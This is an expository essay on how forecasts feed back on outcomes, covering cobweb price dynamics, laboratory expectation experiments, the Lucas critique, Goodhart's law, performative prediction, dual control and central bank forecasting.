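Economists found the same pattern in farm prices long before machine learning. *Heterogeneous Agent Models* (Hommes, 2005) reviews the cobweb model, in which a crop takes one period to grow, so farmers must decide how much to produce before they know the price. If they expect a high price, they produce more, and the price falls. Classic applications of the model include cycles in hog and corn prices.

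Suppose consumers demand a − d × price and farmers supply s × expected price. The price that makes the two equal is

price = a/d − (s/d) × expected price

This is the running model with m = a/d and b = −s/d. If farmers expect last period's price to continue, the price settles when supply responds to price less strongly than demand does (s < d). Otherwise the swings don't die out. This can happen even if every farmer is small, because the slope comes from many producers acting on the same forecast at once.

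Farmers with longer memories would do better. Suppose they expect the average of all past prices, and m is again 10 and b is −1.5. After a first forecast of 0, their forecasts are 10, 2.5, 3.75 and 3.91, and they approach 4. Averaging works because the share k shrinks with each new price. The economists George Evans and Seppo Honkapohja developed a general theory of when such gradual learning leads to correct forecasts. In the one-line model it does so whenever the slope is below 1, so self-negating feedback never prevents it.

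Strong feedback can still cause very large errors during learning. Suppose the slope is −9 and the correct forecast is 1. A forecaster who averages all past outcomes reaches the correct forecast on the eleventh attempt, but earlier forecasts swing as far as −125 and 127, and the outcomes swing about nine times as far. An agent whose influence has just grown may therefore make a long run of bad forecasts even when, in theory, it will eventually learn.

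These conditions also assume that the supply and demand curves are straight lines. Hommes points out that when they aren't, and farmers correct their expectations only partly, prices in the cobweb model can become chaotic, even if a higher price always lowers demand and raises supply. Chaotic prices follow a fixed rule but never repeat, and tiny differences in the starting price soon lead to quite different paths.

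The strength of feedback also matters in asset markets. In *Are Long-Horizon Expectations (De-)Stabilizing?*, Evans, Hommes and colleagues predict that asset prices will be more volatile when expectations feed back on them more strongly. In their model, feedback is stronger when traders look only a short way ahead. They report that short-horizon markets in a laboratory experiment behaved consistently with this prediction.

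### Switching to the better forecast

Everyone in the basic cobweb model forecasts the same way. Brock and Hommes (1997), in *A Rational Route to Randomness*, let producers choose between methods according to how well each has performed. In their main example, a producer can use last period's price as a free forecast or pay a fee for a perfect forecast of the next price. After each period, more producers choose whichever method earned the higher profit after the fee. A number called the intensity of choice sets how strongly they respond to the difference in profit. At zero they split evenly whatever the profits, and at very high values nearly all of them choose the method that recently earned more.

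A stronger response to profits does not necessarily calm the market, even though it seems more rational. Hommes works through a case in which d is 0.5, s is 1.35 and the fee for a perfect forecast is 1. If every producer used last period's price, which is free, the slope would be −2.7 and the swings would grow. Producers with perfect forecasts damp the swings because they cut output before the price falls. When half of the producers pay for the forecast, each deviation from the equilibrium price is about 0.57 times the size of the last, so the price settles. The market becomes unstable once more than about 68.5% of producers use last period's price.

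Near the equilibrium price the two methods give almost the same forecast, so paying the fee gains a producer almost nothing. The more strongly producers respond to profits (the intensity of choice), the more of them stop paying. Once this intensity passes about 0.77, too few pay for the price to settle, and it starts to alternate between a high and a low value. At much higher intensities, such as 5, the price becomes chaotic. While the price swings are small, most producers use the free method, and the swings grow. When the price moves by more than about 1.22 in one period, the free method costs a producer more than the fee would. Most producers then buy the perfect forecast, which brings the price back near equilibrium, and soon they stop paying again.

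The chaos requires both a market that is unstable when everyone uses the free method and a fee that makes good forecasts not worth buying in calm times. If the perfect forecast is free, the price settles at every intensity of choice, so better forecasting alone doesn't cause the chaos. Nobody's influence on the price grows either, since supply and demand respond exactly as before. Even when the price is chaotic, the producers who pay are never surprised, because the model assumes that their forecasts are perfect. To forecast that well, they would have to know how the market works and how many others are using each method, which is a lot to assume of real farmers.

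### Price forecasting in the laboratory

Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues tested how people forecast when their own forecasts set the price (*Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*, 2009; an earlier working paper, *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems*, 2004, describes the design). They divided 78 people, mostly students, into thirteen markets of six. In each of 50 periods, participants predicted the next price and earned money according to their accuracy. They saw past prices and their own past forecasts, but not the equations or anyone else's forecasts.

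Six of the markets worked like the cobweb model, with a price of 20/21 × (123 − average forecast) plus a little noise. The other seven worked like a share market, where people who expect a higher price buy and push the price up. Their price was 20/21 × (3 + average forecast) plus the same noise. The slopes were about −0.95 and +0.95, and the correct forecast was 60 in both types of market. Because both slopes are smaller than 1 in size, prices in both would settle at 60 if everyone used the last price as their forecast.

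In the negative-feedback markets, prices swung widely at first, but in most cases they settled very close to 60 well before the tenth period. In the positive-feedback markets, participants' forecasts came together almost at once, but the price did not settle. It usually drifted slowly above and below 60, though the swings showed some tendency to shrink. In two of the seven markets the price stayed mostly above 60, and it was unclear whether it would ever converge.

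The reason is that a wrong forecast produces a much larger error under negative feedback than under positive feedback. Suppose all six people forecast 70. With negative feedback the price is about 50.5, so they miss by 19.5 and can all see that something is wrong. With positive feedback the price is about 69.5. The miss is half a unit, no larger than the typical noise, so they have little reason to change their forecasts.

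Participants in the positive-feedback markets could also do well by extending the line through the last two prices. If they all did exactly that and there were no noise, the price would swing around 60 in waves about 29 periods long, each roughly half the height of the last. This resembles the slow oscillation the experimenters saw. With negative feedback, the same habit would more than double each deviation, which gives people a strong reason to abandon it.

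The experiment varied the sign of the feedback but kept its strength fixed, so it can't show what happens as influence grows. A one-unit change in one participant's forecast moved the price by only about 0.16. The combined slope reached 0.95 because the six participants tended to forecast alike, even though they couldn't see each other's answers. This made the positive-feedback markets sensitive to individual slips, and in one of them a single very wrong forecast in the seventh period sent the price far off course.

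Yet participants in both kinds of market earned close to the maximum for accuracy, so for most of them a price that never settled was about as easy to forecast as one that did. Four of the seven positive-feedback groups even earned more than the negative-feedback groups did overall, because they had no difficult opening phase.

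## Why past relationships break under a new policy

In the laboratory markets, the equation that turned forecasts into prices stayed the same for all 50 periods, so what participants learned early remained useful later. A government or central bank can't count on this, because people respond to its actions partly according to what they expect it to do next. If it adopts a new policy, their expectations change, and how they respond may change too. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after the argument in Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976).

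### An example with unemployment and inflation

Suppose that unemployment, in per cent, follows the equation

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

so firms hire more people when prices rise faster than expected. For many years inflation has stayed near 2%, with small surprises up and down, and everyone has expected 2%. A statistician who compares unemployment with inflation over those years will find that

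unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation

This fits every year exactly. It also suggests that the central bank could keep unemployment at 4% by keeping inflation at 4%.

In the first year the plan works. Inflation rises to 4% while people still expect 2%, and unemployment falls to 4%. But if the bank keeps inflation at 4%, people come to expect it, and unemployment goes back to 5%. The equation that fits the data is now

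unemployment = 7 − 0.5 × inflation

The statistician might attribute this shift to bad luck and recommend 6% inflation, which would again work only until people expected it. *Policy Analysis with Econometric Models* (Sims, 1982) discusses a similar example from Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, in which economists can keep repeating the mistake until inflation is so high that raising it further no longer looks worthwhile.

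The constant 6 in the statistician's first equation was really 5 plus half the inflation people expected. The statistician could not have learned this from the data, because expected inflation never changed.

### Why the parameters depend on the policy

When Lucas wrote, economists evaluated policies with large statistical models of the form

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, shock)

Here y is the state of the economy, x is the policy (tax rates, for example), and θ is a list of numbers that describe how people behave, such as the share of extra income that households spend. In the previous section, θ stood for the settings of a forecaster's model. Economists estimated θ from past data and then tried different values of x to predict what each policy would do. The method works only if θ stays the same when the policy changes.

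Lucas argued that it generally won't, because people choose how much to spend, invest or produce partly on the basis of what they expect. He described policy as a rule, x(t) = G(y(t), λ, shock), in which λ (lambda) stands for the numbers that define the rule. The economy then follows

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), shock)

A new policy changes λ, which affects the economy directly through x and also changes people's behaviour through θ(λ). An economist whose data all come from one rule has seen only one value of θ(λ). In the unemployment example, λ is the usual rate of inflation, and the constant in the statistician's equation is 5 + 0.5 × λ.

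One of Lucas's examples shows how large the resulting error can be. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how tax changes affect firms' purchases of equipment, assuming that firms regard every change as permanent. But a government that offers a tax credit to fight a recession wants firms to see it as temporary, so that they buy now instead of later.

Suppose a machine costs 100 and loses 15% of its value each year, and a firm's cost of capital is 14% a year. These are the rates Lucas used. Buying the machine costs the firm 114 by the end of the year, when the machine is worth 85, so a year's use costs 29. A permanent 10% tax credit lowers the price of a new machine to 90. It also lowers the value of a year-old machine to 76.5, because buyers can get the credit on a new one. A year's use now costs 26.1, or 2.9 less than before.

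Now suppose the credit lasts for only one year at a time and is then absent for five years on average. While it is available, the firm pays 90 for a machine that will be worth 85 next year, when the credit has gone. A year's use costs 17.6. While the credit is absent, it has a one-in-five chance of returning next year and reducing the machine's value, so a year's use costs 30.7 on average. The credit's arrival therefore saves the firm 13.1, about 4.5 times as much as before.

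In Lucas's model, the amount of equipment that firms want rises in proportion to this saving. An economist who treated the temporary credit as permanent would predict less than a quarter of its effect. If the credit came and went every other year, its effect would be about seven times that of a permanent one. Lucas thought these differences would probably be somewhat smaller in a model where firms took longer to adjust.

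A new rule can also change how strongly people respond. In Lucas's account of inflation and output, sellers see the price in their own market but can't tell at once whether a rise is specific to their product or part of a general rise in prices. They produce more only to the extent that they think it is specific. If τ² is the variance of prices in individual markets around the general level, and σ² is the variance of the general level around what people expected, sellers attribute a share

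τ² / (σ² + τ²)

of any unexpected price rise to their own market. When the two variances are equal, this share is a half. If the government makes general prices more erratic and σ² triples, the share falls to a quarter, and each surprise raises output by half as much as before. So a government that often uses surprise inflation to raise output gradually loses the power to do so.

Lucas accepted that the models of his day were good at short-term forecasting, but he argued that this was no evidence that they could be used to evaluate policies, partly because forecasters kept adjusting them. If a model's recent predictions had been too high, its users lowered the constant in the equation. The statistician in the unemployment example could do the same and would soon forecast unemployment correctly at 4% inflation, but the adjusted equation would still give the wrong unemployment rate for 6% inflation.

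Goodhart's law is closely related to the Lucas critique. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical relationship is likely to break down once policymakers try to use it to control the economy. He had in mind the relationship between the amount of money in the British economy, incomes and interest rates. It had seemed stable enough for the authorities to use, but it broke down after they removed direct controls on bank lending in September 1971. In *Reflexivity of Anticipations in Economics and Political Economy*, Patomäki doubts that attempts to control the money supply caused the breakdown. He argues instead that deregulation led banks to cut their margins to compete for business and to lend far more. Goodhart's law predicts that a relationship will fail but doesn't specify why, so it is hard to count this case for or against it. The Lucas critique does explain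 the failure, by holding that people's expectations change with the policy rule.

### Ordinary changes of policy

Sims agreed that the critique was correct in principle but thought economists had made too much of it. Permanent changes of rule must be rare, since a rule that changed often would not be permanent. Most policy decisions are of a kind that people have seen before. Parties with different aims take turns in power, and the public knows that each change may be reversed.

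Suppose one party prefers 2% inflation, another prefers 4%, and power has changed hands many times. The historical record contains both policies and people's reactions to each change of government. A statistician can use it to learn what usually happens when the 4% party wins, without a theory of how people form expectations. Sims compares this to predicting the effect of a tax on peanuts. If the tax has often gone up and down for unrelated reasons, an economist can measure its effect on the price without estimating supply and demand separately.

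Sims sees the critique as a special case of the familiar warning that statistical models become unreliable far outside the conditions they were fitted to. He credits the economists who developed the critique with showing that a policy can be unprecedented because of its pattern as well as its size. If a policy variable typically changes by about 3% a quarter, up or down at random, a 25% rise in one quarter is far outside past experience. Twelve 3% rises in a row are too, even though each one is ordinary.

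He also thought that economists would notice when a relationship had changed. In the unemployment example, a statistician who experimented with past inflation rates would find that unemployment depends roughly on the difference between current inflation and its recent average. This is close to the true equation and would lead to sensible advice. But the statistician could discover it only after the central bank had raised inflation and kept it high for a while. An agent that learns this way finds out how people respond to a new policy only after imposing it on them.

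Sims (2007) recalled in *Monetary Policy Models* that many economists had taken the critique to mean they had nothing useful to say about month-to-month decisions. They studied the choice of permanent rules instead.

### Modest interventions

If the critique matters only when people think the rule has changed, a central bank needs to know which of its actions would make them think so. Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, separate an action's direct effect, which is what would happen if people's beliefs about the rule stayed the same, from its expectations-formation effect, which is what happens because those beliefs change. They call an intervention modest if it doesn't significantly change those beliefs.

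In a model built to study when beliefs change, the central bank follows one of two rules. Under one rule the money supply grows by about 3% a year on average, and under the other by about 13%. The low-growth rule typically lasts 30 years and the high-growth rule 10 years. People know both rules but not which one is in force, so each month they compare how likely the latest money growth would be under each rule and update their beliefs by Bayes' theorem. They begin 98% sure that the low-growth rule is in force.

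In one simulation, the bank keeps the low-growth rule but lets money grow slightly faster than the rule implies in each of 48 months. The extra growth is two-thirds of a standard deviation of the usual monthly surprise, so no single month looks odd. But 48 such surprises in the same direction are very unlikely to occur by chance. By the end, people think there is only a 4% chance that the low-growth rule is still in force. This change in belief lowers output by nearly 4%, which cancels almost all of the direct boost from faster money growth.

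In another simulation, the bank produces the same total surprise in only four months. People quickly become almost certain that the rule has changed, but they change their minds once the surprises stop. This temporary belief affects output a good deal in the first months and hardly at all after four years. Over four years, a small, long action is therefore more likely to make a model's forecasts wrong than a large, brief one.

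The result also depends on which other rules people think are possible. Leeper and Zha loosely matched the two rules to American data, with average money growth of 6.4% and 9.4% a year. The same 48 months of small surprises then hardly affected beliefs. Money growth was also less steady under the high-growth rule, so a long run of small surprises didn't look like evidence for it. The surprises still raised prices by 19% and output by 4% relative to the baseline.

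A real central bank can't observe what rules people have in mind, so Leeper and Zha's test uses only the direct effect:

modesty statistic = direct effect ÷ its usual standard deviation

The standard deviation is that of the effects ordinary policy surprises would produce over the same period. If the statistic's absolute value is near or above 2, they class the intervention as immodest. Surprises under an unchanged rule would produce an effect that large only about one time in twenty, so people would have reason to suspect that the rule had changed.

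Leeper and Zha applied the test to a statistical model of the American economy, which they estimated from monthly data for 1959 to 1998. They measured the effects of several interest-rate policies after four years:

| Federal Reserve policy | Output | Prices | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the rate at 8.20% for four years from September 1990 | −7.09 | −4.51 | 6.69 |
| Follow the actual path from October 1990 to January 1991 | 0.10 | 0.19 | −0.02 |
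| Follow a tighter path in the same four months | −0.69 | −1.49 | 0.04 |
| Follow the actual path from February to May 1994 | −0.28 | −0.53 | 0.07 |

Central banks often publish forecasts that assume a constant rate, but the Federal Reserve usually changes its rate as the economy changes. If it held the rate at 8.20% for four years, it would depart further and further from its usual behaviour, and people would probably notice.

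The modest policies still had important effects. The tighter path in 1990 would have raised the rate to 8.95%, while the actual rate fell to 6.91%. According to the model, tightening would have raised the chance of a recession in 1991 from 27% to 53%, and the chance of inflation staying below 5.5% in both 1992 and 1993 from 36% to 57%. So a large actor can sometimes change outcomes substantially and still predict the results from past data.

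The test can be wrong in both directions. A large direct effect doesn't always change beliefs, as the simulation with the American figures shows. Leeper and Zha also note that if people are already unsure about the current rule, an apparently modest action can change their beliefs enough to spoil the forecast. And because the test compares an action with the actor's own past, it is of little use to an agent that has just become much larger, a problem covered in a later section.

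### Whether the critique shows up in data

Economists have had trouble finding the critique's effects in real economies. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, examined the evidence in every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper. They found virtually no evidence that supported the critique.

They also reported evidence against the Lucas critique from tests of what econometricians call super exogeneity. The researcher estimates an equation for people's behaviour over a period in which policy changed, then checks whether the equation's parameters changed when policy did. If they stayed the same, the critique doesn't apply to that equation. Ericsson and Irons used the test on Britain's demand for money, the kind of relationship that had prompted Goodhart's law, and concluded that the critique didn't apply to it. They noted that many studies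 of other relationships had reached the same conclusion. *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), which combined the results of earlier studies statistically, found that support for the critique disappeared when it discounted studies with questionable models.

But these tests may fail to detect the problem. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, simulated an economy in which people's behaviour changed substantially with the policy rule. His results suggest that the super-exogeneity test can't detect this change in small samples. Economists usually have only small samples, since a single country produces just 120 quarterly figures in 30 years. Researchers who run stability tests also often assume that random shocks were equally large before and after the policy change. If they weren't, the tests can miss a real change in behaviour.

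Lindé's result greatly weakens the evidence against the critique, because even many studies that find no change prove little if they all used a test that would have missed one. It doesn't show that the critique matters in real economies, since Lindé built it into his simulated one. Economists may also have found no change because the policies they studied didn't differ much. Leeper and Zha found that the American economy responded to interest-rate surprises in broadly the same way whether or not they included the years after 1979, when the Federal Reserve turned sharply against inflation. They concluded that the Fed had followed either a single rule since 1959 or rules too similar to tell apart statistically.

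That would fit Sims's view of ordinary policy, but drastic changes remain almost untested because governments rarely make them. According to the critique, those changes should disrupt past relationships the most.

### Modelling the response

A forecaster who knows about the critique can try to predict how people will respond to a new policy. Lucas's approach was to build models from parameters that policy doesn't affect. Economists call these "deep" or structural parameters, and they typically describe what people want and what firms can produce. In the unemployment example, the structural parameters are the 5 and the 0.5 in the true equation. A forecaster who knows both numbers, and knows that people will come to expect 4% inflation, can correctly predict that unemployment will return to 5%.

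A forecaster who uses such a model must assume that the deep parameters are stable and must have the right theory of expectations. Estrella and Fuhrer noted in *Are Deep Parameters Stable?* (2003) that economists had spent years building these models but had put relatively little effort into testing whether the critique mattered empirically. Lucas's account of sellers shows that even a number like 0.5 may depend on how erratic the government has made prices.

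The usual theory of expectations is that people understand the policy and respond to it as well as they can. Sims warned that this is not a cautious assumption. In a game where one player's loss is the other's gain, you can safely plan for an opponent who knows your strategy, because you will do at least as well if the opponent doesn't know it. But a government doesn't gain when the public makes mistakes, so if people understand a policy less well than the government assumed, the results may be much worse than it expected.

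Lucas thought economists could predict how people would respond to a rule that the government had explained and the public understood. If policy changes through a series of unexplained decisions, people learn about it slowly and unevenly, and he believed no conceivable model could forecast the result. He concluded that policymakers who want to predict how citizens will respond must take them "into their confidence". Sims replied that the public has good reason to doubt such announcements, because governments often gain by breaking their promises once people have acted on them.

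In *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf (2023) propose a method that needs much less theory. It uses past policy surprises, including news about policy in later years. Suppose that, in the past, an unannounced rise in inflation from 2% to 4% lowered unemployment to 4%, while a rise that people knew about a year ahead left it at 5%. A permanent rise that nobody foresaw combines the two cases, because it is a surprise in its first year and expected in every year after that. The forecaster can therefore predict unemployment of 4% in the first year and 5% from then on, without knowing the equation behind these figures.

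The method assumes that effects add up in this simple way and that people care only about the path they expect policy to take, not about the rule that produces it. Lucas's sellers violate the second assumption, because the rule affects how they interpret every price they see. The method also needs surprises about policy at many future dates, and economists have identified only a few kinds.

Machine-learning researchers face a similar problem with models that make predictions about individuals. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Celestine Mendler-Dünner, Frances Ding and Yixin Wang (2022) suggest treating each recorded prediction as a possible cause of the outcome. For example, a bank would keep the risk score it gave each borrower and train a new model to predict default from both the score and the borrower's finances. It could then estimate in advance how defaults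 would change if it scored people differently.

Banks normally calculate the score from a borrower's finances, so two borrowers with identical finances have identical scores, and a bank can't tell from the data how much of the risk of default comes from the score itself. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang identify three situations in which the effects of the score and the finances can be separated. The bank may have added some randomness to the scores, or rounded them so that some borrowers with nearly the same finances received different scores. Or its scores may depend on finances in a more complicated way than defaults do. In each case the bank must have recorded the scores as well as the outcomes.

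This method assumes that a borrower will respond to a given score the same way under the new model as under the old one. That is plausible if a high score matters only because it raises the interest rate, but less so if people respond to what they think the score means. If the bank began giving most applicants high scores, a high score might no longer worry anyone. The critique would then apply to the new model too, since the bank trained it on responses to the old way of scoring.

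A forecaster can escape the critique by modelling how people respond to the policy, but only with the right kind of data or a theory that makes up for the lack of it. More data of the same kind don't help. In the unemployment example, the statistician's equation would perfectly fit another thousand years in which everyone expected 2% inflation, but advice based on it would be just as wrong. Surveys of expected inflation would help only if the answers varied, and the central bank would still have to know how expectations would change under a policy it had never tried.

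The bank could learn more from other countries. If otherwise similar countries had long had 4% inflation and their unemployment was no lower, that would be strong evidence against the plan. An agent with no close equivalent, such as a company that runs the only navigation app in a country, has fewer such comparisons, so it has to rely more on theory or on trying new policies itself.

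## What an agent can learn from data it has altered

A navigation company can try a new forecasting model in one city before releasing it to every driver. But the drivers in the trial respond to the forecasts, so the company records traffic that its own model has changed. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) asked in *Performative Learning Theory* how much one can learn from such records about people outside the trial.

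They proved an upper limit on how much worse a model can do on people outside the trial than on the records it learned from. Suppose the trial has n people, and at most m of them change in response to each round of predictions. In the version that Rodemann and colleagues applied to data, the limit has the form

extra error ≤ sampling term + B × √(m/n)

The sampling term accounts for the chance that the trial group is unrepresentative, and it shrinks towards zero as n grows. The second term shrinks only if a smaller share of people respond. Expanding a trial from 10,000 drivers to a million does not reduce this term if 3% respond in both cases. B depends partly on how strongly people react and on how many times the company retrains its model on the altered records. If reactions are strong enough, B grows exponentially with the number of rounds of retraining.

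Rodemann and colleagues illustrated the limit with German employment records. They took 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012 and treated a simple risk model as if job centres had used it to assign training. Within 14 days, the records of 1,816 people, about 3%, had changed in at least one respect. With 95% probability, the extra error was then at most about 0.30, measured by a standard penalty for wrong probabilities on which a forecaster who gives everyone a 50% chance scores 0.69. The altered records account for about 0.29 of that limit, and their part would have doubled if 12% of the records had changed.

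The 0.30 figure is an upper bound, and the true gap may be far smaller. Rodemann and colleagues call the exercise an illustration because a real application would need records of past predictions, which are usually unavailable. Without them, it is hard to tell how many of the 1,816 people changed because of a prediction.

Rodemann and colleagues also simulated a training programme for another 41,585 job seekers. The agency trained between 1% and 50% of them, starting with those at the highest predicted risk, and everyone it trained found work. The limit on the error rose as the agency trained more people, and they conclude that the model's predictions become less reliable. But the simulation shows only that the guarantee becomes weaker. An agency that kept a list of the people it trained could predict their outcomes perfectly, since all of them find work. The limit can't reflect this because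 it is derived from how many people respond, with very few assumptions about how they respond.

For the same reason, the limit has to allow for the very unlucky case where people in the trial fulfil the predictions and everyone else negates them. Suppose the agency runs its trial in Bavaria, where a high risk score discourages job seekers and they stay unemployed, while in the rest of Germany a high score gets them useful training and they find work. The model would look accurate in Bavaria but fail elsewhere, and retraining it on Bavarian records would only make the agency more confident in it. If the agency chose its trial offices at random from the whole country, people in the trial would be unlikely to react so differently from everyone else.

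Altered records are still useful. Rodemann and colleagues show that an institution gets the best guarantee by keeping the model it trained on the original data and using the later records to estimate how many people will respond. If 30 people in a trial of 1,000 respond, the institution can be 95% confident that fewer than 3.9% of the whole population would. If ten such trials each get 30 responses, that upper limit falls to 3.3%.

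### The thermostat problem

An agent that controls an outcome well can hide the effect of its own actions. A thermostat runs the furnace longer on cold days, so the room stays at 20 degrees. Someone who compared daily gas use with room temperature would find no correlation, and might conclude that the furnace doesn't heat the room.

A small model shows what happens to the agent's forecasts in such a case:

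outcome = s + e + action

The agent sees s before it acts but cannot foresee e. The two are independent, each with a mean of zero and a variance (average squared distance from the mean) of 1. If the agent does nothing, the outcome has a variance of 2, and the agent's best forecast is s, with an error variance of 1.

Now suppose the agent always chooses an action of −s. The outcome is then just e, so its variance falls from 2 to 1. The best forecast is now zero, and the variance of the forecast error is still 1. The agent has halved the variance of the outcome without changing how accurately it can forecast it. But its forecast used to explain half of the variation in outcomes and now explains none, and neither s nor the action shows any correlation with the outcome.

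This does no harm to an agent that already knows how its actions work. But an agent that doesn't know can't find out from these data. Suppose the true equation is

outcome = g × s + e + c × action

and the agent knows neither g nor c. As long as its action is −s, the outcome is (g − c) × s + e. The agent sees no trace of s in the outcome, so it can conclude that g equals c, but nothing more. Perhaps both are 1. Perhaps both are 0, which would mean that s is harmless and the action useless. Or perhaps both are 2. All three possibilities fit the record equally well, however long it is, but they imply very different things about what would happen if the agent stopped acting. The variance of the outcome would be 2 in the first case, 1 in the second and 5 in the third.

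Records from before the agent started acting would help, because they would show g. They would be a poorer guide if people had since changed their behaviour in response to the agent's policy, as in the Lucas critique.

### What an experiment costs

The agent can learn c by adding a random amount x to its usual action. If the action is −s + x, and g and c both equal 1, the outcome is e + x. The agent knows each value of x, so it can estimate c from how much the outcome changes with x. If it instead compared the outcome with its whole action, and x had a variance of 0.25, it would estimate c at 0.2 rather than 1, because most of the variation in the action only cancels s.

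After n rounds, the typical error in the agent's estimate of c is

1 / √(n × variance of x)

If x has a variance of 0.25, the typical error in the estimate of c after 100 rounds is 0.2, and the variance of the outcome during those rounds is 1.25 instead of 1. A more cautious agent could give x a variance of only 0.01, but it would need 2,500 rounds to learn c equally well. In both cases the added variance totals 25. The agent can spread this disturbance over more rounds, but it can't reduce the total without making its estimate less precise.

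Control engineers call this problem dual control, because each action both moves the outcome and produces information about how the outcome responds. Alexander Feldbaum developed the theory in the Soviet Union around 1960. An agent that considers only the current round will never experiment on purpose, since x only makes that round worse. But learning c may still justify the experiment if the agent's goal changes later. Suppose the agent wants to raise the average outcome to 5 and wrongly believes that c is 2. It will raise its action by 2.5 and fall short by 2.5, which adds 6.25 to the average squared miss in each round. Four such rounds would add as much squared miss as the whole experiment. They would also show the agent that it was wrong about c, since a change of policy is an experiment if nothing else changes at the same time.

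When an agent predicts outcomes in people's lives, its experiments can harm those people. Suppose that training raises a job seeker's chance of finding work from 40% to 60%, and that an agency with 1,000 high-risk job seekers withholds training from 100 of them at random. About 20 fewer people will find work, and the agency's estimate of the effect will typically be off by about 5 percentage points. Rodemann and colleagues note that institutions that use a model everywhere often can't randomise its use or keep a control group. Experimenting is even harder for a central bank, because it sets one interest rate for the whole economy.

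### American inflation after 1984

If a central bank offsets the changes in inflation it foresees, inflation should vary less, and the statistics that used to help predict it should become less useful. American data fit this pattern. *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?* (Stock and Watson, 2007) compares forecasting methods over 1970–1983 and 1984–2004, estimating each method using only data from before the forecast date. The table gives typical errors, in percentage points, for forecasts of inflation over the next year. The last two rows are calculated from the relative errors the paper reports.

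| Method | 1970–1983 | 1984–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model of past inflation | 1.89 | 0.62 |
| The same model with unemployment added | 1.77 | 0.75 |
| Assume the same inflation as last year | 1.95 | 0.58 |

All three methods became much more accurate in the later period. But adding unemployment, which had improved the forecasts in the earlier period, now made them worse. Assuming that inflation would stay the same gave better forecasts than either statistical model.

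In the thermostat model the forecast error stays the same, while here it fell by more than half. A possible reason is that forecasters had to look a year ahead, so the Federal Reserve could respond to news that arrived during the year and cancel some disturbances they could not have foreseen. Stock and Watson also split the movements of inflation into lasting and temporary changes. The typical quarterly size of the lasting changes fell from nearly 1.5 points in the 1970s and early 1980s to less than 0.2 points after 1990, while that of the temporary ones stayed about the same. Monetary policy works slowly, so it should affect lasting changes more than temporary ones.

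Stock and Watson call a change in monetary policy the obvious explanation, but they did not test it, and they warn that "obvious explanations are not always the right ones". The structure of the economy may have changed, or the shocks that hit it may have become smaller. Unemployment and other measures of economic activity also varied less after the mid-1980s, which left less variation to forecast from. These comparisons are imprecise, so some of the apparent change may be due to chance.

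The choice of benchmark matters too. *Has U.S. Inflation Really Become Harder to Forecast?*, a reply to Stock and Watson, used a model in which current inflation can depend on later as well as earlier inflation. Against that benchmark, it found little change in forecast accuracy.

Stock and Watson's data end in 2004, before the surge in inflation of 2021 and 2022. If successful policy had been hiding the effect of unemployment on prices, that effect should be easier to see in years when the Federal Reserve let inflation rise. But the pandemic and the jump in energy prices make those years hard to interpret.

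Sims described a similar pattern in American output in a published comment on Morris and Shin's *Central Bank Transparency and the Signal Value of Prices* (2005). Output growth had become less variable, and the drop in variability was concentrated in the part that forecasters could predict. He argued that better monetary policy would produce this pattern if it can smooth short-run fluctuations but can't do much about longer ones. He also cited Peter Tulip's study of central bank forecasts, which found that forecasts up to about a year ahead had become significantly more accurate. Two-year-ahead forecasts had become less accurate, but the change was not statistically significant.

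### Prices that reflect the central bank

A central bank that can't learn enough from its own record can look at what other people expect. Traders have their own information, and bond prices partly reveal how much inflation they foresee. In *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, Bernanke and Woodford (1997) examined the idea that a central bank should adjust policy until traders expect inflation to be on target. They found that a strict version of this policy is typically inconsistent with a rational-expectations equilibrium, in which people make the best forecasts they can with the information they have.

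Suppose a central bank targets 2% inflation, and traders can see a disturbance s that will push inflation to 2 + s unless the bank acts. If the bank managed to keep the traders' forecasts at exactly 2%, the forecasts would contain no information about s. The bank would then not know what to offset, and inflation would be 2 + s. The traders would expect this, so they would not forecast 2%.

The bank could instead lower inflation by k points for every point by which forecasts exceed 2%. Traders allow for this response, so they forecast 2 + s/(1 + k) percent. If s is 1 and k is 3, they forecast 2.25%, the bank lowers inflation by 0.75 points, and the forecast is correct. If k is 9, they forecast 2.1%, which is also correct. The more strongly the bank responds, the closer inflation stays to its target, but the less information forecasts carry about s.

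The bank also multiplies any mistake it makes in reading the forecasts by k. Suppose s is typically about 1 point and the bank typically misreads the forecasts by 0.1 points. With k at 3, inflation typically misses the target by about 0.4 points. With k at 9, it misses by about 0.9, which is hardly better than doing nothing. Bernanke and Woodford concluded that private forecasts may contain useful information, but that a central bank must ultimately rely on its own structural model of the economy.

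The economist Paul Samuelson compared a central bank that follows the markets to a monkey seeing a mirror for the first time, which reacts to its own reflection without recognising it. Morris and Shin (2018) named this the reflection problem and modelled it in *Central Bank Forward Guidance and the Signal Value of Market Prices*. In their model the bank wants its policy to match the true state of the economy. Each of many traders has some private information about the state, and all of them also see a shared signal, which Morris and Shin interpret as conventional wisdom. The bank doesn't use this shared signal directly. It sets

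policy = λ × average market action + (1 − λ) × its own survey

where λ is the weight it gives to the market. Traders mainly want to guess the bank's policy correctly.

If traders relied only on their private information, their errors would cancel out in the average, and the market would show the bank the exact state of the economy. But policy depends on the average action, so each trader has to guess what the others will do. Everyone sees the conventional wisdom, which makes it a better guide to other traders' actions than private information is. Traders therefore give their private information a weight of only

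β(1 − wλ) / (α + β(1 − wλ))

Here β is the precision of private information (one divided by its variance), α is the precision of the conventional wisdom, and w is how much traders care about matching the bank's policy rather than the true state. The weight falls as λ rises. In Morris and Shin's numerical example, traders care only about matching the policy (w = 1), private information has a precision of 2, and the conventional wisdom and the bank's survey each have a precision of 1. The table adds the bank's average squared error, which follows from their formula.

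| Bank's weight on the market (λ) | Traders' weight on private information | Bank's average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
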